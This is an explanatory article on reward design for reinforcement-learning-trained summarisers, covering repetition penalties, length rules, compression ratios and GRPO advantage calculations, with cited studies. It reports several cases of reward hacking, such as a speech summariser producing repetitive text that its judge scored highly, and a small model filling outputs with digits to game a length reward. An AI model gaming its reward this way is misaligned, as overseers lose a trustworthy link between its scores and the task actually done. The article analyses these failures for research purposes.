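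Real templates don't always shift position. Hugging Face's *summary_loop10* page, for the 10-word model, lists four candidate summaries of an article on boulder tracks on Mars. Three begin "Here's what you need to know about" and the fourth begins "Here's what we know so far about". The rule could catch this opening, since "Here's what" stays in the same position, but only if more than half of recent summaries used it. The phrase was still a likely output after training, but four candidates for a single article can't show how often the model used it.

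### Penalties on single words

The Summary Loop gives a whole summary one score, so the penalty for a repeated phrase also lowers the probability of the acceptable words around it. The effect on those words tends to average out over many samples, because they also occur in summaries that are not penalised. A more direct method is to penalise the word where the fault occurs.

Ding and Soricut (2017), in *Cold-Start Reinforcement Learning with Softmax Policy Gradient*, did this for a model that writes news headlines. Their method builds a training headline one word at a time. At some steps, chosen at random, it draws the next word from the model's own predictions. At the others it picks the word that adds most to the headline's ROUGE score, and training raises the probability of only these reward-chosen words. The penalties enter at the same steps:

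- −1 if the word is the same as the word before it;
- −1 if the word is the end symbol and the headline is still shorter than the human one.

The method multiplies the sum of the ROUGE gain and the penalties by 10,000 before choosing a word, which almost entirely prevents the model from learning to write doubled words. Because the method builds headlines greedily, it can skip straight to a word near the end of the human headline, after which stopping appears to be the best choice. The end-symbol penalty corrects for this.

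Before the doubled-word penalty was added, one output read "bosnian pm's resignation provokes political political political crisis". Afterwards it ended "provokes political turmoil". Another, which had contained "big" six times in a row, became "the big league is a big place". Average ROUGE-L rose by only about 0.1 points, less than the standard error of about 0.2 that Ding and Soricut report for their scores. Either repeated words were uncommon or they barely affect ROUGE, and in both cases an overall quality score would be a poor way to judge whether the penalty worked.

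More recent evidence on where to place a penalty comes from AI agents. *DeLoop* (2026) describes GRPO training for an 8-billion-parameter agent that tended to repeat the same actions. Before training, it looped in 57.3 per cent of tasks. A penalty on each looping action cut this to 15.0 per cent, while a single loop reward for the whole episode cut it only to 47.3 per cent. The gap may be smaller for summarisers, because an agent's action is a much larger unit than a word and an episode is longer than a summary. In both cases, though, one score for the whole sequence does not show which step went wrong, and GRPO gets no training signal if every run in a group gets the same score.

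### Rules in text simplification

Text simplification, which means rewriting a passage in plainer language while keeping its content, shares many failure modes with summarisation. Researchers have used other rules to guard against them.

In *Keep it Simple*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) trained a model to simplify news paragraphs. Its reward multiplies scores for fluency, simplicity and retained content, each between 0 and 1, but drops to 0 if the text fails either of two pass-or-fail guard-rails. A candidate with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would earn about 0.5 if it passed both. All candidates that fail a check get the same reward, whereas a fixed deduction would still rank a good faulty text above a poor one.

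The length check requires the output to have between 0.6 and 1.5 times as many words as the original. The team chose this range because 98 per cent of simplifications by professional editors fall inside it, which is a sensible way to limit false alarms. To catch invented facts, a program extracts the named people, places and organisations from both texts, and a second check fails if the output contains a name missing from the original. The team acknowledge that a human editor might legitimately replace "La Paz" with "Bolivia", but they kept the rule because new names in machine-written text were mostly errors.

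The rule missed many errors. Laban and colleagues call it rudimentary and note that their trained models still wrote false statements. In one sample, the original text said that 54 of 70 planned library camps "were held virtually". The simplified version said they were "held mostly", which makes no sense but introduces no new name.

They also trained three versions of the simplifier, each with one main score removed, but kept the guard-rails in all of them. As in the Summary Loop, the effect of the guard-rails is therefore unmeasured. They did not stop the version without a fluency score from writing strings of fragments such as "NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated. A major milestone". Its outputs averaged 1.02 times the length of the original, well inside the permitted range, and scored higher than the full model's on SARI, a standard metric that compares the words a simplifier adds, keeps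 and deletes with those in human versions.

The fluency score in this system first relied on a fixed language model, which proved vulnerable to tricks such as odd capitalisation. The team therefore added a classifier trained to distinguish the simplifier's paragraphs from real ones, and retrained it whenever 2,000 new examples had accumulated. Such a classifier can detect a recurring fault that nobody has described, but it also means that the reward keeps changing during training.

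A 2026 system started from a fault that the developers had already seen. Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, found that their 7-billion-parameter model often failed to emit its end token and wrote on until it hit the maximum length. The extra text often raised its SARI score, because more words meant more chances to match the human version. Rewarding SARI alone could have taught the model to ramble every time. They used

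R = max(0, SARI/100 − P_copy) × P_len.

P_copy is 0.5 if the output is identical to the source sentence and the human version is not, and otherwise 0. P_len is 1 if the output is at most five words longer than the human version. Beyond that it is exp(−4 × extra words / human length). With a 20-word human version, an output of 25 words keeps its full reward, but adding one more word cuts the reward to 30 per cent. An output of 30 words keeps 14 per cent.

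Almost half of the outputs triggered the length penalty at the start of training, and between 0 and 5 per cent did later. Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues trained one model for each of three languages and none without the penalties, so this isn't a controlled comparison either. It is still better evidence than the Summary Loop's trigger rates, because it includes a starting point and because the unpenalised metric had favoured long outputs. Simplification improved modestly. On Catalan sentences simplified by experts, the model trained on English data gained 1.2 SARI points (95 per cent interval 0.2 to 2.2), while the models trained on Catalan and Spanish translations of the data showed no reliable change.

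All of these rules have exceptions in both directions:

| Rule | Acceptable text that loses reward | Poor text that passes |
|---|---|---|
| No doubled word (2017) | "Sirhan Sirhan", "had had" | A loop of two or more words |
| No ending before the human length (2017) | A complete headline that is shorter than the human one | Padding up to the human length |
| Length 0.6 to 1.5 times the original (2021) | A justified deep cut to a wordy paragraph | Fragments of the right total length |
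| No new names (2021) | "Bolivia" for "La Paz" | A false claim about people already named |
| No exact copy (2026) | A source sentence that was already simple | A copy with one comma changed |
| At most five words over the human length (2026) | A longer explanation of a difficult term | Up to five words of padding |

The Summary Loop's repetition rule would suit the 2026 simplifier poorly, because repetition can be part of good writing for readers with cognitive disabilities. The simplifier's prompt, drawn from European guidelines for easy-to-read text, instructs the model to repeat important information where necessary and to explain any difficult words it has to use.

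### Preference pairs instead of rules

A developer can also rely on a judge to detect faults. In *Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-Modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to summarise recordings directly from the audio. In one stage, the model wrote summaries and was trained to bring its next-token probabilities closer to those of GPT-4o, which worked from text. This raised quality on two sets of English meetings but also produced loops. Asked to list the television shows mentioned in a conversation, the model repeated "How to Get Away". Ling and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, since GPT-4o gave high scores to the degenerate text. Their explanation is plausible because a language model usually assigns a high probability to a phrase that has already occurred several times.

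Their remedy was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs without a separate reward model. The summariser wrote two summaries of each recording, and GPT-4.1 picked the better one. The team dropped pairs for which GPT-4.1 returned no preference. Training then made the chosen summary more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it had been under the starting model. The rejected summaries often contained repetition or invented content.

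| Test set | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| In-house English meetings | 6.05 | 6.36 |
| AMI, public English meetings | 5.75 | 6.26 |
| FLORAS, recordings in several languages | 4.93 | 5.74 |

GPT-4.1 gave the scores, which run from 1 to 7. Because it had also chosen the training pairs, some of the gain may reflect its own preferences. Ling and colleagues did not count repetitions separately, so how far DPO reduced looping is unclear. In principle, a judge can reject two sentences that repeat one idea in different words and accept a summary that uses "Bank of England" twice, both cases that a three-word rule gets wrong. But a preference for one summary over another doesn't record the reason for it, and if the judge overlooks or favours a fault, the summariser will learn the same bias.

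Rules can also be combined with preference training. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, published in July 2026, describes a method for reasoning models that get stuck repeating themselves. A detector flags any passage that repeats at least four times over at least 60 characters, so ordinary repetition is not flagged. The program then finds the first token of the first repeat and trains the model to prefer other plausible tokens only at that position. The share of looping outputs fell from 10.2 to 1.4 per cent in an early version of one of the company's models, and from 22.9 to 1 per cent in Qwen3.5-4B.

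These rates don't transfer to summaries, because reasoning traces are far longer and loop more readily. After the first round of training, other tokens sometimes began to trigger loops, a finding that probably does apply to summaries. Liquid AI recommends repeating the whole procedure to catch these tokens. Training for too long also created new loops.

### Blocking repeats during generation

A penalty during training changes what the policy tends to write but does not guarantee that any single output avoids the fault. A block during generation, such as the one Paulus and colleagues placed on repeated three-word sequences, prevents the repetition in every output but leaves the policy unchanged. When the model would have repeated itself, it has to take its next choice, which can be a worse word or a slight variation on the blocked phrase. Ding and Soricut applied their doubled-word rule both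 in training and at test time.

The page for the 46-word Summary Loop model on Hugging Face illustrates the variation problem. Its sample code blocks any repeat of six consecutive tokens. One candidate summary of the Mars article contains "has been spotted elsewhere on the red planet" and, two sentences later, "have been spotted elsewhere on the Red Planet". The capital letter makes a different token, so the block does not apply. Similar repeats in other candidates are not blocked because they use "the planet", or "everywhere" instead of "elsewhere". All four candidates also contain "been spotted elsewhere" three times, which the training penalty should have discouraged. This example does not measure how often the model repeats itself, because it covers only one article and the code searches for the most probable text instead of sampling as in training.

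Softer methods lower the probability of a repeat without forbidding it. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes a method called DRY, which looks for the longest stretch at the end of the text so far that also occurs earlier. It then penalises the token that would continue the match by subtracting

λ × β^(n − L)

from that token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Here n is the length of the match, L is the length that goes unpunished, and λ and β set the strength. With common defaults (λ = 0.8, β = 1.75, L = 2), a four-token match costs 2.45, which cuts the odds of the next token to about a twelfth. An eight-token match costs 23, which makes it practically impossible. A repeated three-word name thus gets a nudge and a long loop gets something close to a ban, a gradation that the Summary Loop's fixed 2 points lack.

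In tests on models with 1.5 billion to 120 billion parameters, DRY reduced the rate at which models extended earlier passages by 47 per cent. On two large models it roughly halved looping without lowering benchmark scores, while the standard alternatives reduced performance somewhat. According to *Don't Repeat Yourself*, this is because the alternatives penalise repeated individual tokens or short sequences, and a penalty strong enough to stop a loop often damages fluency or formatting as well.

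DRY also has a list of exempt tokens, called sequence breakers, which usually includes line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. These protect formatting that repeats by design, such as speaker labels, but each one restarts the search for a match. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) proves that this limits the penalty. In a loop of short lines, the match never grows longer than one line, so the penalty stays small however often the line repeats. The model's confidence in the next repeat can then rise until the penalty is too small to break the loop. The paper lists short lines, quoted dialogue and structured records as vulnerable to this problem, and a summary written as brief bullet points has the same form.

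## Word budgets and length penalties

Penalties for faulty text don't specify how long a sound summary should be. Developers control length with five main kinds of rule. In the formulas below, Q is the quality score, L is the length of the summary, B is a budget or target, D is the length of the document, and c is a penalty that the developer chooses.

| Rule | Reward in its simplest form | Length that earns the most |
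|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at a cap | Q of the first B words | At most B, and close to B if Q rises with length |
| Fixed penalty above a cap | Q if L is at most B, otherwise −c | The same, but the policy has to stop by itself |
| Charge per word | Q − c × L | The point where another word would add less than c to Q |
| Target with a tolerance band | Q − c × (distance outside the band around B) | Anywhere in the band, depending on Q |
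| Target compression ratio k | Q − c × (gap between D/L and k) | About D/k, so longer documents get longer summaries |

### Hard caps

The Summary Loop stops generating at its word cap but does not penalise length below it. Its coverage score also tends to rise with length. Across human-written headlines and summaries, Laban and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between the number of words and the raw share of blanks filled. Training therefore pushes summaries towards the cap. The 10-word model quickly learned to use most of its allowance, averaging 9.7 words after ten days of training.

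The same cap might do nothing with a different quality score. *Reinforced Abstractive Summarization with Adaptive Length Controlling* (2021) notes that the length of a ROUGE-trained summary depends on the version of ROUGE. Rewarding recall leads to long summaries and rewarding precision to short ones. The F1 version balances the two but doesn't show whether a summary has exceeded a limit.

A fixed penalty above the cap is the oldest form of length control in this field. Ryang and Abekawa (2012), in *Framework of Automatic Text Summarization Using Reinforcement Learning*, described their work as the first to apply reinforcement learning to text summarisation. Their system was extractive. It started with an empty summary, added one sentence at a time and ended by choosing a "finish" action, which earned

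r = score(S) if L(S) ≤ K, and r = −1 if L(S) > K.

Every step before finishing earned 0. The limit K was 665 bytes, or roughly 100 English words, and the score rewarded sentences that were relevant to the documents and different from each other. Once a summary exceeded the limit, the only action left was to finish and take the penalty. The system also replaced the 104 numbers that normally described the summary, such as the words covered and the length used, with a single marker meaning "not a summary".

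The system scored 39.0 on ROUGE-1 across 50 clusters of ten documents each. A strong optimisation method from 2009 also scored 39.0, and the best entrant in the 2004 competition that supplied the data scored 38.3. The penalty suited this set-up because the system was trained from scratch on each cluster, with 300 attempts at assembling a summary, and its input included how much of the length limit it had used.

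A language model that starts out far above the limit has more trouble learning to write shorter summaries. A summary one word too long gets the same penalty as one ten times too long, so if all the samples are over the limit, the reward doesn't favour the shorter ones. Some developers use a reward of zero instead of a negative number, which deters long summaries only if those within the limit usually earn more than zero.

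The Summary Loop in effect combines a cut-off with a fixed penalty, because its penalty for unfinished sentences applies to any summary cut off at the length cap.

### A charge for every word

The coverage scores that Laban and colleagues measured for the opening words of news articles can illustrate how a charge per word affects length. The first 10 words scored 0.094, the first 24 scored 0.203 and the first 46 scored 0.315. The table multiplies these by 5, the weight of coverage in the Summary Loop, ignores fluency, and subtracts a charge for each word. (The Summary Loop itself has no such charge.)

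| Summary | Before the charge | 0.02 per word | 0.03 per word | 0.04 per word | 0.05 per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| First 10 words | 0.470 | 0.270 | 0.170 | **0.070** | −0.030 |
| First 24 words | 1.015 | 0.535 | **0.295** | 0.055 | −0.185 |
| First 46 words | 1.575 | **0.655** | 0.195 | −0.265 | −0.725 |

With a penalty of 0.02 per word, the longest summary scores highest. At 0.03 the 24-word summary does, and at 0.05 an empty one does. This happens because later words add less to the score. The first 10 words add an average of 0.047 points each, the next 14 add 0.039 and the last 22 add 0.025. Raising the penalty from 0.025 to less than twice that is therefore enough to change the best summary from the longest to an empty one.

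A developer who wanted 24 words would need a length penalty between about 0.026 and 0.038, and that range holds only for the average article. If an article's coverage scores are all a fifth lower than average, a penalty of 0.04 makes the empty summary the best choice, although the best summary of the average article still has 10 words. Doubling the weight of coverage would double every threshold. The thresholds also change during training, because as a policy learns to pack more key words into each sentence, each word adds more to the coverage score. The trained Summary Loop's longest summaries averaged 47 words and scored 0.404, compared with 0.315 for an article's first 46 words.

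A per-word penalty controls summary length only indirectly. The developer sets the penalty, but the length also depends on how much reward each extra word earns, which varies with the document and the stage of training.

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports the effect of a badly chosen length penalty on a small model that writes out solutions to arithmetic problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.005 per token. After 50 steps of GRPO, the average length on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had dropped from 78 to 29 tokens, and accuracy from 53.9 to 35.6 per cent. By this formula, the average reward still rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, because the reduction in the length penalty was larger than the reward lost through wrong answers. Training also included a KL penalty, which did not prevent the decline.

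The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that length penalties tend to make the accuracy of reasoning models collapse abruptly, often early in training. It describes one remedy, GRPO-λ, which adjusts the reward according to the share of correct answers in each group. Summarisation has no such clear signal of failure, because a summary that has lost a useful detail may still look acceptable.

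The recent reconstruction-trained summariser of Zhang and colleagues has a length penalty equal to a weight, λ, times the share of the maximum budget that the summary uses. The quality score is the sum of the precision and recall of the reconstructed history, so it ranges from 0 to 2. At λ = 0.1, the best of the four values tested, a summary that uses its whole budget loses 0.1, or a twentieth of the highest possible quality score.

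Even at this scale, the choice of λ mattered. With λ at 0.1, an agent relying on the summaries scored 0.48 on DeepSearchQA, a test of web research, and the summariser scored 0.47 on LongMemEval-S, a test of memory for long conversations. With λ at 0.2, the scores fell to 0.45 and 0.38, a drop that Zhang and colleagues attribute to overly aggressive compression. With λ at 0.01, the summaries became unnecessarily long without a proportional gain. The researchers did not report a run without the length penalty.

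GRPO's division by the standard deviation may help explain why such a small length penalty has an effect. If all the summaries in a group allow equally good reconstructions, their rewards differ only because of length, and the division makes the advantages as large at λ = 0.01 as at λ = 0.5. The value of λ matters when longer summaries also allow better reconstructions.

The trained model still shortened the history by 90 per cent on DeepSearchQA, compared with 92 per cent before training, and the agent's score rose from 0.29 to 0.48. With the full history, the agent scored 0.52 at about four and a half times the cost.

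A further experiment kept the length penalty but replaced the reconstruction reward with a judge model's overall rating of the summary. The DeepSearchQA score was 0.41 and the LongMemEval-S score was 0.36, below the untrained model's 0.43. The same length penalty can therefore accompany quite different results, depending on which information the model is rewarded for keeping.

### Targets and tolerance bands

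A developer who knows what length is wanted can reward closeness to it. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* does this with

R_len = exp(−|L − B| / B),

where B is a desired length that the team worked out on a small validation set. In early trials, summaries had run to as much as five times the target. With a target of 200 tokens, a summary of 180 tokens would earn 0.90, one of 400 would earn 0.37 and one of 1,000 would earn 0.02.

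The formula is much more lenient towards summaries that are too short. An empty summary misses the target by exactly B, so it earns 0.37, the same as a summary of twice the desired length. The quality reward therefore has to rule out near-empty text. It compares the topics of the summary with those of each source document, so a summary that leaves out most of them scores lower on coverage.

To decide how much the length reward should count, the team measured each reward's standard deviation on about 5 per cent of the training data and divided the reward's weight by it. They then doubled the weight of the topic reward, so a typical difference in topic score counts about twice as much as a typical difference in length score, whatever scales the two scores use.

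The team also tried counting both sentences and tokens, and counting tokens kept the summaries much closer to the target. One likely reason is that a policy with a sentence budget can write longer sentences.

An exact target penalises every deviation, including one that makes a summary better. A tolerance band removes the penalty for small deviations. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) uses one to train models that imitate the people who talk to AI systems. It divides the length of the model's response by that of the real person's response and charges nothing if the ratio falls within a set range. Outside the range, the penalty is

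p = min(λ_short × v_short + λ_long × v_long, p_cap),

where v_short and v_long are the relative amounts by which the response is too short or too long. Short responses carry the larger weight. The developers chose the settings by looking at the responses the model gave before reinforcement learning. The maximum, p_cap, stops one wildly long response from dominating an update, but beyond that point the penalty no longer distinguishes bad lengths from worse ones.

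Inside the band, the quality score alone determines the summary's length. A content reward would probably push the length towards the upper limit, and a faithfulness reward towards the lower one.

### Compression ratios

A fixed target makes little sense when documents vary greatly in length, so some developers set the summary's length as a share of the document's. *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards* (2019) used a reward term that kept the proportion of selected words close to a threshold. *Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and Deployment* (2025), which shortens job descriptions, sets a maximum share and penalises only summaries that exceed it.

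Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization*, needed a ratio to stop summaries from shrinking. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using scores from UniEval, an automatic evaluator of coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. When UniEval was the only reward, summary length collapsed, which they attributed to instability in GRPO. The reward may also have contributed, because a single plain sentence can be coherent, fluent and consistent with an article while leaving most of it out.

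Their remedy was a further reward,

R = 1 / (1 + (x / 16)²),

where x is the gap between the summary's compression ratio, D/L, and the average ratio of the human summaries in the training data. The curve is nearly flat close to the human average, which leaves the policy some room to explore, and falls quickly further out.

The effect of dividing by the summary's length is easy to miss. Suppose the human summaries are on average a sixteenth as long as their articles, and the article has 800 words:

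| Length of summary | Compression ratio | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 160 | 0.01 |
| 25 words | 32 | 0.50 |
| 50 words | 16 | 1.00 |
| 100 words | 8 | 0.80 |
| 800 words (the whole article) | 1 | 0.53 |

A summary of half the usual length scores slightly lower than a copy of the entire article. The ratio can grow almost without limit as a summary shrinks, but it can only fall towards 1 as the summary gets longer. The formula therefore protects strongly against collapse, the problem Song and colleagues had encountered, but only weakly against copying.

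The main contribution of the work is hypervolume optimisation, a way of combining several scores. Adding scores together lets a large gain on one make up for a poor result on another. Song and colleagues instead take each score's margin over the lowest in the group, add 0.1, limit the result to 0.99 and multiply the results:

r = product over all scores k of min(0.99, r_k − lowest r_k in the group + 0.1).

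A summary that beats the lowest scores by 0.2 on each of two measures earns (0.2 + 0.1) × (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.09. A summary with the same total margin, but all of it on one measure, earns (0.4 + 0.1) × (0 + 0.1) = 0.05.

On CNN/Daily Mail articles, the average UniEval score rose from 0.879 for the untrained model to 0.922 with ordinary GRPO and 0.943 with hypervolume optimisation. GPT-4 scored 0.921. On summaries of US legislation, the untrained model scored 0.892, ordinary GRPO 0.912, hypervolume optimisation 0.928 and GPT-4 0.904.

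These figures are weak evidence that the summaries improved, because UniEval supplied both the training reward and the test. Training should raise the score it maximises, and GPT-4 was not trained to maximise this one. Song and colleagues report no human ratings and do not say how short the collapsed summaries were. They also do not compare runs with and without the length reward, so its separate effect is unknown.

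### Telling the model its budget

A length rule can work whether or not the model receives the budget as input. If the budget appears only in the reward, the policy learns one limit for all documents, and changing that limit requires new training. This is why the Summary Loop needed a separate model for each of its three lengths. A single model can learn to follow whatever number the user gives if the budget is part of the input and the reward depends on it.

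In 2022, Hyun, Wang and colleagues, in *Generating Multiple-Length Summaries via Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization*, trained a model to shorten news sentences to 8, 10 or 13 words, and another to shorten them to 30, 40 or 50 per cent of their original length. The input began with the target, for instance "8:". The reward added scores for content and fluency to

R_L = exp(−|L − B| / σ).

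The constant σ sets how quickly the reward falls. With σ = 1, a summary that misses by 5 words receives 0.007 and one that misses by 10 receives 0.00005, so moderate and large misses receive almost the same reward. With σ = 10, the same summaries receive 0.61 and 0.37, and with σ = 100 they receive 0.95 and 0.90. Of the three, σ = 10 worked best.

Hyun and colleagues' model wrote 7.9 words on average when asked for 8, and 9.9 when asked for 10. When asked for half the original length, it wrote 14.8 words, which was close to half. Most of this control came from a training step before reinforcement learning. In that step, they scrambled news sentences by moving, deleting and inserting words, put the original length in front of each scrambled sentence, and trained the model to restore the original. After this step alone, the model wrote 7.8 words when asked for 8 and 9.9 when asked for 10.

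Reinforcement learning then raised ROUGE-1 for the 8-word summaries from 23.5 to 29.1. The length reward seems mainly to have preserved an existing skill while the other rewards improved the content. A model that skipped the preparatory step took longer to learn to satisfy the length reward.

Training on several lengths together also helped the shortest summaries a little. Hyun and colleagues gave a summary a bonus for resembling a better summary of the same sentence at another length. The bonus raised ROUGE-1 by 0.6 points at 8 words and by less than 0.2 at 10.

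Reasoning models use the same approach. Aggarwal and Welleck's 2025 method, LCPO, appends a token budget to each question. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* explains, one version penalises any deviation from the budget, and another applies a soft penalty above it. Zhang and colleagues state a token limit in their summariser's prompt and separately reduce its reward for each token it uses.

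### Comparing reward shapes

Language models often miss a requested length when they have not been trained to meet it. Fujikoshi and Okadome (2025), in the conference proceedings *Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support Systems*, asked a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters for summaries of "about" a given number of words. Only 9.5 per cent of its summaries came within a tenth of the target. They then used GRPO to compare four rewards based only on length.

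The prompts asked for exactly, about, within or more than a certain number of words, or for a length between two numbers. The English targets lay between 50 and 150 words. Here, miss means the distance from the permitted range:

- The yes/no reward gives 1 for a permitted length and 0 for any other.
- The plateau reward is minus the miss, so all permitted lengths earn the same.
- The linear proximity reward also takes off half a point for each word by which a summary falls short of 90 per cent of a maximum (or exceeds 110 per cent of a minimum).
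- The exponential proximity reward has the same aim but multiplies the reward by a constant factor for each word, so it levels off for very large misses.

The plateau shape follows earlier work in which a 30-word summary got full marks when the instruction was to stay within 100 words. The two proximity rewards were meant to correct this, assuming that someone who asks for up to 100 words would usually prefer 90 words to 30.

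The results for Llama on 1,000 CNN/Daily Mail articles were:

| Training reward | All instructions obeyed | Average miss, in words | "Within" instructions obeyed | Average words short of 90% of the "within" limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 21.2 | 99.0% | 33 |
| Yes/no | 49.9% | 9.9 | 95.5% | 23 |
| Plateau | 70.5% | 1.7 | 96.5% | 19 |
| Linear proximity | 59.6% | 2.4 | 56.5% | 0.2 |
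| Exponential proximity | 61.2% | 2.1 | 61.5% | 0.4 |

(The last column follows from the published scores and the reward formulas.)

The yes/no reward did worst of the four, and its training was the least stable. Part of the reason must be that the model so rarely earned it. The untrained model hit an "exactly" target 0.5 per cent of the time. At that rate, a group of four samples, the size used in this study, has about a 2 per cent chance of containing a hit, and the model learns nothing from a group without one. On Japanese news articles, the model trained with this reward obeyed length instructions slightly less often than the untrained model.

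The "within" results matter most for using a length limit as a guard-rail. The untrained model nearly always stayed within a maximum because it wrote far less than the limit allowed. The plateau reward preserved most of that margin. The proximity rewards brought summaries close to the limit but also led the model to exceed it in roughly two out of five cases, typically by about 5 words.

The formulas give a higher reward to a summary slightly over the limit than to one well under it. With a limit of 100 words, the exponential reward gives 0.95 to a 105-word summary and 0.90 to a 70-word one. The linear reward ranks them the same way.

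Fujikoshi and Okadome consider the exponential reward a good practical balance, which is reasonable if the requested length is a guide for the reader. If the summary has to fit a fixed space, the plateau reward is better. The proximity term can't explain the whole gap between them, because the exponential reward also did worse on "between" instructions, where both rewards treat every permitted length alike. It obeyed 64.5 per cent of those instructions, against 83.0 per cent for the plateau reward.

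The second model, a version of Gemma of similar size, showed no overall trade-off. It obeyed 57.4 per cent of instructions in English and 43.4 per cent in Japanese when trained with the exponential reward, and 57.1 and 40.1 per cent with the plateau reward. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences this small may not recur. In both models and both languages, a graded reward taught length better than a yes/no one.

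The effect on quality was small on average. Two judge models rated the summaries out of 20 for faithfulness, coverage, coherence and fluency combined, and were not given the requested length. On the English articles, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the untrained Llama 17.8, the version trained on the plateau reward 17.1 and the version trained on the exponential reward 17.2.

In Japanese, the exponential reward raised ROUGE-L from 24.0 to 26.1, but Gemini's rating of the same model fell from 15.0 to 14.3, and GPT-4.1's from 13.2 to 12.3. Fujikoshi and Okadome read the higher ROUGE-L as an improvement in quality, but they attribute it to the summaries becoming closer in form to the short human-written ones, which can happen without any gain in accuracy.

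A reading of the English summaries showed that the trained models included more names, figures and causal links, and sometimes invented them. One article reported the death of a woman, Cerys Potter, on a rafting trip in Turkey, and the conviction of four men, who had ten days to appeal. Asked for a summary within 60 words, the model trained on the exponential reward wrote 56. The summary earned the maximum reward under the formula, although it gave the woman an age, 42, that the article did not mention, and stated that her family was appealing against the verdict.

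## How large a penalty should be

The Summary Loop deducts 2 points for a fault from summaries that otherwise earn about 2.6, so a single fault removes most of the reward. The same deduction would outweigh a quality score that runs from 0 to 1, but would hardly matter against one that runs to 100. The scale alone is not enough to predict the penalty's effect, because training acts on the advantage, which depends on the other summaries in the comparison and on how the algorithm scales the differences between them.

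### One group of four summaries

Suppose a policy trained with GRPO writes four summaries of an article, with quality scores of 0.80, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.45. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.152, so the best summary, A, has an advantage of (0.80 − 0.625) / 0.152 = 1.15. Now suppose A is the only summary that repeats a phrase. The table shows all four advantages for different deductions from A's score.

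| Deduction from A | A (0.80) | B (0.75) | C (0.50) | D (0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.15 | 0.82 | −0.82 | −1.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 1.18 | −0.78 | −1.18 |
| 0.5 | −1.23 | 1.54 | 0 | −0.31 |
| 2 | −1.71 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| 10 | −1.73 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

With a deduction of 0.1, A is still above average, and training makes its repeated phrase more likely. At about 0.23, A's reward equals the mean of the other three, and any larger deduction makes the phrase less likely. A deduction of 0.5 therefore discourages A, but it also raises C from −0.82 to 0, although C itself is unchanged.

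A deduction of 2 brings A's advantage close to the lowest possible in a group of four, about −1.73, so raising the deduction to 10 lowers that advantage only slightly further. The larger deduction mainly affects the clean summaries. At 10, training encourages D, the worst of them, almost as strongly as B. In groups where the fault occurs, an oversized penalty teaches the policy very little beyond avoiding the fault.

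Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, give the general formula. If the reward is R + λS, where R is quality and S is a penalty or length score with weight λ, the GRPO advantage is

A = [(R − μ_R) + λ(S − μ_S)] / √(σ_R² + λ²σ_S² + 2λσ_RS).

Here μ stands for a group mean, σ for a standard deviation and σ_RS for the covariance of the two scores. The penalty's influence depends on the size of λσ_S relative to σ_R. A developer who knows the weight but not the usual spread of quality scores within a group can't predict the penalty's effect. The spread also changes during training, so an unchanged penalty gains influence if the policy becomes more consistent and its quality scores draw closer together.

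Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards together and then normalises the sum. *GDPO* (2026) instead normalises each reward within the group, adds the results and rescales them across the whole batch. In the example, the penalty alone then contributes −1.73 to A and +0.58 to each of the others, whether the deduction is 0.1 or 10. With equal weights, A's total is −0.58 and D's is −0.57 before the final rescaling. The size of the deduction no longer matters, but the developer still has to decide how much weight to give the penalty relative to quality.

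### When every summary has the fault

If all four summaries repeat a phrase, a deduction of 0.5 changes their rewards to 0.30, 0.25, 0 and −0.05. The mean also falls by 0.5, to 0.125, and the standard deviation stays the same, so the advantages are 1.15, 0.82, −0.82 and −1.15, as they would be without the penalty. A deduction of 50 would also cancel, because S − μ_S in the formula is zero for every summary.

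The penalty also cancels in self-critical training when the greedy and sampled summaries have the same fault. In PPO the cancellation takes longer because the value network must first learn to predict the penalty. After that, incurring the penalty no longer lowers the advantage.

A fault that is common but not universal causes a milder version of the problem. If A, B and C repeat a phrase and D does not, a deduction of 0.5 gives the four summaries advantages of 0.31, 0, −1.54 and 1.23. Training strongly favours D but still encourages A, even though A repeats the phrase. A penalty is therefore most useful while the policy produces both faulty and clean summaries. A developer who adds one after almost every summary has the fault may see no effect.

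Mukherjee's blog post *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes an informal experiment that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to write 20-character summaries of Reddit posts. The reward was minus the absolute difference between the summary's length and 20 characters, and did not depend on content. GRPO compared eight samples per post, and generation stopped at 256 tokens. Before training had covered 1% of the data, the model was filling all 256 tokens with random numbers. All eight samples had the same length and therefore the same reward, so every advantage was zero.

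The reward for writing 20 characters probably led to 256 tokens of numbers because the reward counted characters while the limit counted tokens. A token of ordinary English averages about four characters, so a text that runs to the limit has roughly 1,000 characters and scores about −980. If each digit is one token, a string of digits that runs to the limit has only 256 characters and scores −236. A policy that had not learned to stop could therefore raise its reward a lot just by switching to shorter tokens. Stopping early would have scored far higher, but once all eight samples ran to the limit, the policy had no example of stopping early to learn from.

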